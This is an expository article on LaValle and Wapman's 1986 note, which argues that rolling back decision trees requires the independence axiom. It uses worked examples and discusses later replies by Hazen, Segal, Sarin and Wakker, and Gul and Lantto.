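# LaValle and Wapman's result: rolling back decision trees requires the independence axiom

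## Decision trees, rolling back and the independence axiom

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem in which a person makes a choice, learns something, and perhaps chooses again. Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under risk, usually settle the last choices in the tree first, replace each with a single value, and work back to the start. In 1986 Irving LaValle and Kenneth Wapman published a four-page note about this method in *Management Science*, titled *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* The independence axiom is part of expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Many people make choices that violate it, and by 1986 several economists were defending theories that do without it. The note therefore bears on which methods an analyst may use for which clients, and on whether consistency from one choice to the next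 forces a rational person to maximize expected utility.

### A tree solved twice

In a decision tree, the person chooses the branch at a decision node, drawn as a square, and a random event determines it at a chance node, drawn as a circle. Huntley and Troffaes (2012) give a small example in *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*. We take their payoffs to be in thousands of dollars and their opening event to be the toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the person has no decision to make and receives a ticket that pays $3,000 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If it lands heads, the person reaches a decision node and chooses between a sure $1,000 and a ticket that pays $2,000 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Each ticket is a lottery, which in this literature means a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

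Suppose the person cares only about expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Rolling back starts at the decision node. The ticket there has an expected value of 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,200, which is more than $1,000, so the analyst replaces the node with $1,200. The tails ticket also has an expected value of $1,200 (0.4 × $3,000). The tree is now a coin toss between $1,200 and $1,200, so it is worth $1,200.

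The other method begins with plans, which are sets of choices covering every decision node that might come up. This tree has only two plans, "if heads, take the ticket" and "if heads, take the $1,000". Multiplying the probabilities along each path turns a plan into a one-stage lottery.

| Plan | Lottery over final payoffs | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| If heads, take the ticket | $3,000 with probability 0.2; $2,000 with 0.3; nothing with 0.5 | $1,200 |
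| If heads, take the $1,000 | $3,000 with probability 0.2; $1,000 with 0.5; nothing with 0.3 | $1,100 |

The ticket is again the best choice, with the same value. Theorists call the tree with its stages intact the extensive form of the problem, and the single choice among whole plans the normal form. Here, rolling back the extensive form leads to the plan that is best in the normal form.

The agreement holds because the tails side of the tree adds $600 to both plans and so drops out of the comparison. This leaves the $200 difference between the two options at the decision node, which is halved because heads comes up half the time, but halving it doesn't change which option is better. The agreement can fail only where the probability of reaching the node is zero. If heads were impossible, the plans would tie, although the ticket would still be the better option at the node itself. Huntley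 and Troffaes give this as an example of how expected utility can go wrong here.

Analysts want the two methods to agree because listing every plan soon becomes impractical. If a chance node has ten branches, each leading to a choice between two options, the normal form has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, while rolling back takes only ten comparisons. This shortcut depends on the analyst solving each node without knowing what the person would do at the others. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, single out this condition as essential to the technique.

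Few people care only about expected value, however. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, retells the standard example, which Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Every possible stopping point adds 50 cents to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would give up more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people weigh the utility of money and not the money itself. In modern notation, a lottery that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ has the expected utility

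p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u is the person's utility function, and the person prefers whichever lottery has more of it. With logarithmic utility and $50,000 of wealth, Machina puts the value of Bernoulli's game at about $9. That figure is the game's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery.

When a client dislikes risk, an analyst replaces a node with its certainty equivalent. Suppose the person in the coin-toss tree has a utility equal to the square root of the payoff. The heads ticket now has a certainty equivalent of only $720, so the person should take the sure $1,000 at the decision node. The tails ticket has a certainty equivalent of $480, and a coin toss between $1,000 and $480 is worth about $716. Comparing whole plans gives the same advice, since the plan with the sure $1,000 is worth about $716 and the plan with the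 ticket about $594. The recommendation has changed, but the two methods still agree because utilities enter the sum as dollars did before, and the tails side still adds the same amount to both plans and drops out.

### What the axiom requires

The independence axiom states this dropping-out as a condition on preferences, with no mention of utility. It uses the idea of a mixture. For two lotteries P and R and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αP + (1−α)R is the lottery that gives each outcome α times its probability under P plus (1−α) times its probability under R. One can picture it as a two-stage gamble, with P as the prize at probability α and R as the prize otherwise. In its common form the axiom reads:

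P is at least as good as Q exactly when αP + (1−α)R is at least as good as αQ + (1−α)R, for every lottery R and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

The coin-toss tree is an example, with P as the $2,000 ticket, Q as the sure $1,000, R as the tails ticket and α equal to one half. The two plans are then the two mixtures.

In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor gave a simpler version of the axiom that covers only ties and fair coins: if P and Q are equally good, then ½P + ½R and ½Q + ½R are equally good, whatever R is. Taken alone, this version is much weaker, as Denti (2015) points out in *Expected Utility*. Expected utility still follows from it given the other axioms, though the proof is harder. Anyone who wants to derive independence from some other principle therefore needs to prove it only for ties and fair coins.

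The other two axioms are ordering and continuity. Ordering means that the person can compare any two lotteries and that the comparisons are transitive, so if P is at least as good as Q and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly. Together, with continuity in a suitably strong form, they let a theorist give every lottery a score so that better lotteries score higher. They put almost no limit on how the score responds to the probabilities. It may rise steeply when a small chance of disaster is eliminated, but barely move when the same small change happens in the middle of the range. Independence requires the score to be linear in the probabilities, so it must be an expected utility. Machina illustrates the difference with a triangle whose points are all the lotteries over three fixed outcomes.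 Under expected utility, the lines that join equally good lotteries are straight and parallel, so the slope of a single line determines the person's preferences over the whole triangle.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized expected utility in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* without listing the independence axiom, which puzzled readers for years. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, showed that von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it implicitly by mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. Mixing classes makes sense only if replacing one lottery with an equally good one always leaves the mixture equally good, as independence requires. Norman Dalkey saw this in 1949, but few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each published the axiom in the same 1950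 issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud explained the omission in print two years later.

Paul Samuelson hesitated over the independence axiom but accepted it in 1950, persuaded by the idea that the prizes in a mixture are "mutually exclusive". A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, but the prizes in a mixture never arrive together, so one should not affect the value of the other. Machina makes the same argument with a coin toss. Someone will receive R if the coin lands tails, and must say before the toss whether they would like P or Q if it lands heads. Their answer makes no difference if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads they face a simple choice between P and Q. They therefore seem to have no reason to answer differently from how they would choose if there were no coin.

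### The Allais gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais thought that a sensible person might well answer differently. Supporters and critics of expected utility clashed at a 1952 conference on risk in Paris, which Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage attended. Allais presented the example now named after him in 1952 and 1953. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the gambles in their original units, millions of French francs. The person chooses between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

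| Gamble | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1.00 | none |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | none | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | none | 0.90 |

People commonly choose A over B and D over C. They take the certain fortune when it is available, but go for the larger prize when they will most likely get nothing either way. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring A to B means that u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). Preferring D to C gives the reverse inequality, after subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides.

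That calculation counts against expected utility as a whole. To trace the problem to independence, Mongin introduces an auxiliary lottery L, which pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of L is a 10% chance of 500 and a 1% chance of nothing. So A and B both give an 89% chance of 100, and differ only in whether the other 11% gives a sure 100 or L. C and D differ in the same way, except that the 89% chance pays nothing. By independence, what the 89% chance pays should not matter, so whoever prefers A to B should prefer 100 to L and hence C to D. As Mongin notes, the argument also needs the premise that a two-stage gamble is as good as the one-stage gamble with the multiplied probabilities.

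Machina gives a reason why the background might matter. If the 89% branch brings a fortune, a person who misses it has had bad luck and may not want to bear further risk, whereas if it brings nothing, a person who escapes it has had good luck and may be more willing to gamble. His reply to the story about the coin is therefore that what a person wants if it lands heads can depend on what tails would have brought.

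Defenders of the axiom had long treated such choices as mistakes. Savage chose A and D when he first met the problem, but on reflection decided that this was an error. Machina cites three experiments, from 1968 and 1974, in which subjects faced Allais-type problems and then read arguments for and against expected utility. None found a predominant swing towards the choices that expected utility allows. *Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles* (Wakker, 1999) reports a small later test which suggests that poor arithmetic does not explain these choices. The 26 subjects, most of them econometricians, chose between a sure $10 million and a 10/11 chance of $50 million, and between an 11% chance of $10 million and a 10% chance of $50 million. Eighteen of them violated independence.

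People's violations of independence do not by themselves give a decision analyst reason to abandon the axiom, since they may be mistakes that the analyst should help clients correct. Mongin argues from the record of the Paris conference that Allais was making a stronger claim, that a rational and very prudent person may choose as in his example. On Mongin's account, economists began to read the example mainly as evidence about behaviour only in the late 1970s. If Allais was right, an analyst who imposes independence on such a client gives bad advice. The question matters because, as Fishburn and Wakker put it, the standard techniques of decision analysis can be justified only if independence can.

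By the early 1980s there were alternatives to expected utility theory. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, asked how much of the existing analysis could survive the experimental violations of the axiom. Chew Soo Hong and Peter Fishburn kept independence only within each class of equally good lotteries, while John Quiggin kept it only among prospects that rank their outcomes in the same order. Most of this work aimed to describe behaviour, but some of it also aimed to give advice. David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), considered both the money at stake and the regret of finding out that another option would have paid more, and suggested that the enlarged theory might also be a better guide for decision makers. LaValle and Fishburn (1987), in *Decision Analysis Under States-Additive SSB Preferences*, applied to decision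 analysis a theory of Fishburn's that allows cyclic preferences. They showed that linear programming finds the best choice once the problem is in normal form. The usual recursion on the tree was available when preferences were transitive, but in their setting transitive preferences already maximize expected utility.

A person who holds one of the transitive alternatives can still carry out the steps of rolling back. Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, describe the procedure as needing only a certainty equivalent at each node, and a wide class of theories without independence can supply one. LaValle and Wapman asked whether the resulting choices still make up the best plan, as they did in the coin-toss tree.

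## The argument of 1986, step by step

LaValle and Wapman worked at Tulane University's business school. In *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* they claim that Herstein and Milnor's version of the axiom, which concerns ties and fair coins, is necessary for solving a tree recursively. The link between trees and independence was already familiar. Gul and Lantto point out that Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook on decision analysis refers to a similar argument by Robert Schlaifer. LaValle and Wapman applied the point to the procedure analysts use every day.

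This section reconstructs the derivation from the note's abstract and from the descriptions by Gul and Lantto and by Sarin and Wakker, so LaValle and Wapman's own steps may differ in detail.

### From rolling back to the axiom

Suppose a person finds two lotteries P and Q equally good, and let c be the certainty equivalent of both. Let R be any third lottery. Two trees each begin with the toss of a fair coin. In the first, heads leads to P and tails to R. In the second, heads leads to Q and tails to R. Neither tree contains a choice, so the analyst only has to value them.

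To roll back the tree with P, the analyst replaces P with c, which leaves a coin toss between c and R. Rolling back the tree with Q leaves the same coin toss, because Q is also worth c. If the analyst also replaces R with its certainty equivalent, the trees still match, because R is replaced in both. An analyst who rolls back must therefore give the two trees the same value, whatever R is.

In normal form, the two trees are the one-stage lotteries ½P + ½R and ½Q + ½R. If rolling back is to value each tree as the person values its normal form, then

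½P + ½R is as good as ½c + ½R, which is as good as ½Q + ½R.

Without the middle term, this is Herstein and Milnor's axiom. Conversely, if the person prefers one of the two mixtures to the other, rolling back must give the wrong value to at least one of the trees.

The same reasoning works for a biased coin, but Herstein and Milnor's theorem requires only a fair one. Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, give the form of continuity that Herstein and Milnor assumed alongside ordering: if a mixture of two lotteries is at least as good as a third lottery for every proportion in a sequence, it is still at least as good at the limit, and likewise for "at most as good". The resulting utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. So a person who accepts ordering and continuity, and wants rolling back to match the normal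 form in trees as small as these, has to maximize expected utility.

Gul and Lantto describe a version of the argument that includes a choice. Suppose a person choosing between P and Q takes P. Now suppose the person faces the same choice in a larger tree, at a node reached with probability α, and otherwise receives R. An analyst who rolls back this tree solves the node first and so takes P again. The tree's two plans amount to the mixtures αP + (1−α)R and αQ + (1−α)R. If rolling back finds the best plan, the mixture with P must be at least as good as the mixture with Q. This version covers preferences as well as ties, so it leads directly to the common form of the axiom.

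The converse also holds. Under expected utility, the other branches don't affect the comparison, as in the first coin-toss tree, so the best choice at a node is also part of the best plan. The analyst can therefore find the best plan for the whole tree by making the best choice at each node, from the last to the first. Etchart-Vincent (2002) writes in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* that decisions that are best locally are also best globally for someone who maximizes expected utility and multiplies probabilities through the stages.

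### A tree on which the two methods disagree

John Quiggin's theory of 1982, now usually called rank-dependent utility, gives a concrete case of failure. The person lists the outcomes of a lottery from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and values the lottery at

u(x₁) + w(g₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(gₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where gᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The function w turns probabilities into weights, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. In effect, the person starts from the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement after multiplying it by a weight for the chance of doing at least that well. If w(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

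The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) motivates the weights with a coffee drinker who enjoys a second cup as much as the first, but would still rather have one cup for certain than a coin toss between two cups and none. Expected utility can represent this preference only by giving the second cup less utility than the first, which misdescribes someone who likes them equally. Rank-dependent utility can give the cups equal utility and use the weights to represent the caution. If w(p) = p², the coin toss is worth 0.25 × 2 cups, or half a cup.

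Squared weights can also produce the choices in Allais's example. If utility is the square root of the payoff, A is worth 10 and B about 9.92, while D is worth about 0.22 and C about 0.12. The person therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do.

For simplicity, the person in this tree has the coffee drinker's linear utility, so each dollar counts the same, and w(p) is still p². A fair coin pays $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the person chooses between a sure $30 and a gamble that pays $42 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing.

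Rolling back starts at the choice. The gamble is worth 0.8² × $42 = $26.88, which is less than $30, so the analyst takes the $30 and writes that value at the node. This leaves a coin toss between $100 and $30, which is worth $30 + 0.5² × $70 = $47.50.

Now compare whole plans. With the sure $30, the person gets $100 or $30 with equal probability, which is again worth $47.50. With the gamble, the person gets $100 with probability 0.5, $42 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.1. The chance of getting at least $42 is 0.9, so the plan is worth

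0.9² × $42 + 0.5² × ($100 − $42) = $34.02 + $14.50 = $48.52.

| | Take the sure $30 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the node, considered alone | $30.00 | $26.88 |
| Value of the whole plan at the start | $47.50 | $48.52 |

The best plan is to take the gamble, but rolling back selects the $30. By the person's own valuation at the start, that choice costs $1.02.

The gamble looks better from the start than at the node because the person gives a smaller share of the weight to ending up with nothing. At the node, the chance of that outcome is 0.2, and it gets 36% of the weight (1 − 0.8²). In the whole plan, the $100 outcome has a weight of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for the gamble's two outcomes. Of this, $42 gets 0.56 and $0 gets 0.19, so $0 has about 25% of the weight on the heads side. As part of the larger tree, the gamble is as good as a sure $31.36.

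The payoff on tails therefore affects what the person wants on heads. If tails paid less than $39.45, the plan with the sure $30 would be better, and rolling back would select it. Above $39.45, the plan with the gamble is better. A person who violates independence can thus roll back some trees and still choose the best plan, but LaValle and Wapman's result concerns whether the method works in every tree.

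The gamble and a sure $26.88 are equally good on their own, but when each is combined with an even chance of $100, the gamble is worth $48.52 and the sure amount $45.16. This directly violates Herstein and Milnor's axiom, but so far it produces only a wrong value, not a wrong choice. Raising the sure amount slightly produces a wrong choice, because any amount between $26.88 and $31.36, such as $30, beats the gamble at the node but belongs to the worse plan. The same adjustment works for anyone who violates the axiom, prefers more money to less and has continuous preferences, so for every such person there is a tree in which rolling back picks the wrong plan.

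Without the shortcut, the best plan is harder to compute. Jeantet (2008), in *Décision séquentielle dans l’incertain*, reports that finding it under rank-dependent utility is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every large tree. Jeantet's algorithm searches among the plans and uses an upper bound on their value to discard many of them unexamined. On a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* with 75 million decision nodes, it took about 50 minutes with convex weights, a class that includes p². The problem is manageable in such cases, but an analyst can no longer solve each node in isolation. The person may also not want to carry out the best plan once it is found. Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard, in *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, treat this as a conflict between doing best as seen from the start and having little reason to deviate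 later.

### The premises

The derivation uses four assumptions, and the coin example makes it possible to see where each one enters.

Separability is the assumption that a person chooses at a node as if the tree began there, ignoring branches that can no longer occur. Many economists call it consequentialism. It lets the analyst replace P with the same c whatever is on the tails branch. In the example, the gamble is therefore worth $26.88 after heads, whether tails would have paid $100 or nothing. Sarin and Wakker find that the shortcut of valuing each late node on its own relies on this assumption.

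Dynamic consistency means following, at each node, the plan judged best at the start. Etchart-Vincent points out that this is difficult to test because the initial plan exists only in the person's mind. Her solution is to compare two versions of the problem. In one, the person chooses after the coin has landed. In the other, they commit beforehand to what they will take if it lands heads. A dynamically consistent person chooses the same option in both. The person with squared weights commits to the gamble beforehand but takes the $30 after heads if they value the node afresh.

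Sarin and Wakker describe dynamic consistency in rolling back as the assumption that the analyst uses the certainty equivalents from the later nodes, unchanged, at the earlier node. The derivation needs this assumption because c is what P is worth to someone who has already seen heads. It follows that a coin toss between P and R is as good as one between c and R only if the person would also accept c in exchange for P before the toss.

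The premise about two-stage gambles that the Allais argument also needed is usually called reduction. By reduction, an 80% chance of $42 that comes only after heads counts as a 40% chance of $42. According to Sarin and Wakker, LaValle and Wapman assumed reduction in deriving independence. Without it, rolling back would still imply that a coin toss followed by P or R is as good as a coin toss followed by Q or R. But these are two-stage lotteries, and the independence axiom is about how the person ranks one-stage lotteries, so the axiom would not follow.

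The remaining assumption is that a tree and its normal form must give the same answer. Rolling back counts as correct only if it meets this standard. In the example, the analyst applies the person's own formula correctly at each node, and choosing the $30 is a mistake only because comparing whole plans favours the gamble. Gordon Hazen (1987), in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, rejects this standard for people who violate independence.

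LaValle and Wapman's title leaves these conditions implicit in the word "requires." Someone with squared weights can calculate a certainty equivalent at every node and work back to the start, so the procedure itself does not require independence. Independence is required for the results to agree with the normal form, but the title mentions neither this test nor the reduction needed to apply it. Carrying values back is part of rolling back as analysts ordinarily understand it. Separability is less obvious. It enters through the demand that a single rule apply to a node in whatever tree it appears, which Gul and Lantto identify as an implicit premise of the note. Stated in full, the claim is that rolling back every tree by one fixed rule gives the same answers as comparing whole plans, with probabilities multiplied through the stages, only if the person's preferences satisfy the independence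 axiom.

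## Which assumptions do the work

In *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, Hazen claims that most extensive-form analyses are proper without independence, and that the step to reject is the transformation to normal form.

On this view, the person with squared weights does nothing wrong by taking the $30. The plan with the gamble is worth $45.16 when valued stage by stage, less than the $47.50 for the plan with the sure amount. The plan with the gamble is worth $48.52 only when the analyst multiplies the probabilities across the stages. If that step is illegitimate, there is no basis for the supposed loss of $1.02.

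The transformation also moves the choice to before the toss, but in this tree the conflict comes entirely from multiplying the probabilities. A person who commits in advance and still values each plan stage by stage picks the $30, just as they would after heads.

However, refusing to multiply the probabilities can lead this person to pay for a change that leaves the final chances the same. They would pay up to $48.52 for the plan if the gamble were a single ticket, but only $45.16 if the same chances came in two stages. If they already held the two-stage version, they would therefore pay up to $3.36 to have the two draws merged into one. Anyone who thinks that only the final chances matter will call that a waste of money. To defend the payment, one has to hold that a person may reasonably care about how a lottery is staged.

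### Lotteries in stages

Uzi Segal's *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990) develops a theory of preferences over lotteries whose prizes are tickets for further lotteries. It replaces reduction with compound independence, also known as the certainty equivalent mechanism. *Using eye tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries* describes this mechanism as successively replacing the last-stage lotteries with their certainty equivalents. An analyst does the same when rolling back a tree that contains only chance nodes.

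Reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility, but either reduction or compound independence without the other is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. A person with any such preferences can satisfy reduction by multiplying out every two-stage lottery and ranking the results, or satisfy compound independence by replacing every second-stage ticket with its certainty equivalent and ranking what remains. The person with squared weights can follow either procedure, but gets a different value from each. The two procedures always agree only under expected utility.

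LaValle and Wapman's argument therefore does not restrict how someone who rejects reduction ranks one-stage lotteries. Segal rejected reduction partly because the evidence indicated that people do not always obey it but seem to satisfy compound independence. Etchart-Vincent says this approach escapes the usual normative objections but makes probabilities in decision trees awkward to calculate in practice, and suggests that this may explain why few people had pursued it by 2002.

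### The ice-cream vendor

Sarin and Wakker reply to Segal that giving up reduction is not enough. Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the weather first, the crowd first, or both together as a single chance node with four branches. The vendor makes no decision between the two events, so the three drawings should give the same results. Sarin and Wakker call this condition interchangeability.

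They leave the profits open. Suppose that on a cold day a big crowd brings extra costs and few sales, so that the figures are these:

| | Big crowd | Small crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | $400 | $200 |
| Cold | $0 | $100 |

Suppose also that warm and cold are equally likely, that big and small crowds are equally likely in either weather, and that the vendor has linear utility and squared weights. An even chance of two amounts is then worth three quarters of the smaller plus one quarter of the larger. With the weather first, the warm node is worth $250 and the cold node $25, so the tree is worth $81.25. With the crowd first, the big-crowd node is worth $100 and the small-crowd node $125, so the tree is worth $106.25. The single node with four equally likely branches is worth $93.75.

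If someone offers the vendor a sure $90 to stay at home, the vendor should accept according to the drawing that puts the weather first, but refuse according to the other two. The analyst may have chosen the order only to fit the page.

Sarin and Wakker prove that nobody who violates independence can avoid this problem in general. They assume that the vendor's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that more profit is always better. The analyst may use any model to calculate certainty equivalents, and the events need not have known probabilities, so the proof does not depend on multiplying probabilities.

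The proof uses separable events. An event is separable if, when two options give the same profits outside it, the vendor's preference between them does not depend on what those shared profits are. Folding back the tree that starts with the weather means valuing the warm node without looking at the cold one, and vice versa, so "warm" and "cold" are both separable. Folding back the tree that starts with the crowd likewise makes "big crowd" and "small crowd" separable. Since all the drawings must agree, all four events are separable in the single-node version too.

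The rest of the argument uses a theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968. *On separability* gives a close analogue of it: if two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, intersection and differences are also separable, provided that each part makes some difference to the person. "Warm" and "big crowd" overlap when it is warm and the crowd is big. Applying the theorem to each such pair shows that every event in the example is separable.

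When preferences are smooth, the rates at which the vendor would trade a dollar of profit in one case for profit in another show this without the general theorem. Warm-small and cold-big share neither weather nor crowd size, but the vendor can trade profit between them in two steps. One way is through warm-big, trading first within warm weather and then within big crowds. Neither step's rate depends on the profit in cold-small, so the overall rate doesn't either. The other way is through cold-small, trading first within small crowds and then within cold weather, and neither of those rates depends on the profit in warm-big. Both ways of trading must give the same overall rate, so it depends on neither of the other two profits. The same reasoning covers warm-big and cold-small. Every rate of exchange therefore depends only on the two profits involved, so the rest of the table cannot influence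 a comparison.

This is Savage's version of independence, the sure-thing principle, which he stated for events without given probabilities.

The argument needs both orders. With only the weather-first tree and the single node, the vendor could value the warm node with any increasing function, value the cold node with another, combine the two results with a third, and assign the same value to the single node. In the example, the vendor would write $81.25 on both drawings. "Warm" and "cold" are then separable, but a warm case and a cold one are linked only through the value of the whole node, and the rate between them may depend on all four profits. A wide class of theories without independence is therefore still possible.

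Someone might therefore insist that the order of events is part of the problem. In *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, Sarin and Wakker (1998) asked how much freedom this gives. They required a person to use the same family of models in single-stage and multi-stage problems, and they kept separability and dynamic consistency. Under these conditions, they found, rank-dependent and betweenness models can depart from expected utility in at most one stage. Fixing the order therefore does little to help the person with squared weights, who uses them at every stage. The multiple priors model does better, since it can meet all the conditions at once. In that model, a person has several probability distributions in mind and judges each option by its lowest expected utility among them.

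The 1994 result does stop short of full expected utility. For the vendor's four profits x₁ to x₄, it yields a sum

φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃) + φ₄(x₄),

where each φ is continuous and increasing. Expected utility requires in addition that each φ be a probability multiplied by one common utility function. A vendor who values profit by its square root on warm days and dollar for dollar on cold days satisfies independence but not this further condition. Theorists call such preferences state-dependent expected utility. Sarin and Wakker consider the remaining gap small. It closes, for example, if all the events have known probabilities and the vendor accepts interchangeability for every one of them.

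How much this weakens Segal's position depends on what determines the order of the chance nodes. Sarin and Wakker concede that in a psychological experiment the order of events could affect how subjects perceive and value them. In decision analysis, they argue, the analyst chooses the order arbitrarily. Where that is true, their reply succeeds, since a client should not turn down $90 because of the layout of a diagram. Their reply is weaker where the stages really happen one after the other and the client dislikes waiting, or having hopes raised at noon and dashed in the evening. Such a client can reject interchangeability along with reduction, but the analyst must then draw all the chance nodes in the order the client will experience them.

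According to Sarin and Wakker, LaValle reached the same conclusion in 1992 as in 1986, this time from two requirements on alternative representations of a decision tree: invariance and horizon flexibility.

### A different utility function for each tree

Gul and Lantto keep the assumption that Segal gives up. Their decision maker multiplies probabilities through the stages and chooses whichever plans lead to the best one-stage lottery. They relax separability, and with it the note's requirement that one rule apply across all trees. They require only that an analyst be able to solve the final nodes within a single tree independently of one another.

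Gul and Lantto give the example of a commuter who finds two plans for Monday best: drive if it rains and bike if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If the commuter can choose for rain without looking at the choice for sun, then driving in rain and walking in sun must also be among the best plans, and so must taking the bus in rain and biking in sun. Gul and Lantto call this requirement dynamic programming solvability. It does not restrict what the commuter would do in a different tree.

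An analyst who rolls back the commuter's tree records the acceptable options at each node: driving and the bus for rain, biking and walking for sun. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, point out that the analyst cannot use such a record to single out two of the four combinations. They also prove, for a much wider class of choice rules, that backward induction can work even when the solution to a later part of the tree depends on the rest of the tree, so full separability is sufficient for the method but not necessary.

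Gul and Lantto prove that, given continuity and a preference for better chances of higher payoffs, a person meets their requirement, dynamic programming solvability, exactly when the person's preferences satisfy betweenness. Betweenness says that if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of the two is as good as either. Independence implies betweenness because it also covers mixtures of each lottery with any third one. Under betweenness alone, the lines joining equally good lotteries in Machina's triangle must still be straight, but they no longer have to be parallel.

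To see why betweenness is necessary, suppose that P and Q are equally good and that a person will choose between them after a coin toss, whichever way it lands. Choosing the same option on heads and tails amounts to choosing that option outright. If these two plans are best, then choosing P on heads and Q on tails must be equally good. That plan is an even mixture of P and Q, and a biased coin gives mixtures in other proportions.

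Some mixture could also be better than both P and Q. For this case, Gul and Lantto take the best mixture, say one with a 30% chance of P, and build a tree with two nodes. Each node has a 30% chance of being reached and offers a choice between P and Q. The remaining 40% leads straight to Q. Choosing P at one node and Q at the other gives the best mixture, so both plans that do this are optimal. Solving the nodes independently then makes choosing Q at both optimal too, but that plan gives Q for certain, which is worse than the mixture.

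The person with squared weights also fails this weaker test. They are indifferent between a sure $26.88 and the gamble on $42. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two nodes they reach, and at either node they choose between these two options.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| The sure $26.88 on heads and on tails | $26.88 |
| The gamble on heads and on tails | $26.88 |
| The sure $26.88 on one side, the gamble on the other | $24.19 |

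The mixed plan gives $42 with probability 0.4, $26.88 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.9² × $26.88 + 0.4² × $15.12 = $24.19. An analyst who sees a tie at each node and breaks the two ties differently costs the client $2.69. Adjusting the rule to this tree will not help, because the right choice at one node depends on the choice at the other.

Some other preferences violate independence but satisfy betweenness. Suppose someone values a lottery by its average payoff, except that the probability of getting nothing counts double. This is a simple case of weighted utility, one of the theories associated with Chew. If two lotteries have the same weighted average, so does any mixture of them, so betweenness holds. On its own, the gamble is worth 0.8 × $42 ÷ (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = $28, so this person prefers the sure $30. If the choice instead comes after heads,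 and tails pays nothing, the plan with the gamble is worth $16.80 ÷ (0.4 + 2 × 0.6) = $10.50, and the plan with the $30 is worth $15 ÷ (0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = $10. The best plan now includes the gamble, so this person violates independence, and LaValle and Wapman's fixed rule would select the wrong plan.

An analyst can still roll back this tree by using a utility function made for it. The analyst scores each payoff by its distance above or below $10.50, the value of the best plan, and doubles the shortfall when the payoff is nothing. The sure $30 scores 19.5 and the gamble scores 0.8 × 31.5 − 0.2 × 2 × 10.5 = 21, so the analyst correctly picks the gamble. When the choice stands on its own, the best option is worth $30, so the sure amount scores 0 and the gamble scores −2.4, and the analyst correctly picks the sure amount. The person maximizes expected utility within each tree, but the utility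 function changes from tree to tree. Gul and Lantto call this status quo dependent expected utility and prove that it, too, is equivalent to betweenness.

The analyst needs to know the value of the best plan before starting, but Gul and Lantto show how to approximate it when choosing from a list of lotteries. The analyst guesses a value halfway between the worst and best possible payoffs, calculates expected utilities with the utility function for that guess, discards the upper or lower half of the range, and then repeats this with the remaining half. With payoffs between nothing and $100, ten rounds leave only lotteries worth within ten cents of the best. Each round is an ordinary expected utility calculation, so on a tree the analyst can do it by rolling back. This takes more work than rolling back once, but far less than listing every plan.

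Gul and Lantto also defend betweenness without appealing to computation. Machina let the background matter because a person may be disappointed or elated by what a chance event has taken away. But suppose the person reaches a later node that still offers the lottery they judged best at the start, and offers nothing that was not available then. They have lost nothing they wanted, so they should be content to choose that lottery. This condition, which Gul and Lantto call weak consequentialism, is again equivalent to betweenness. They think that arguments for violating even this condition depend on fairness, in cases where a prize cannot be divided, and so matter less to a theory of choice under risk. Betweenness has less support as a description of behaviour, since by their account the experiments had been inconclusive.

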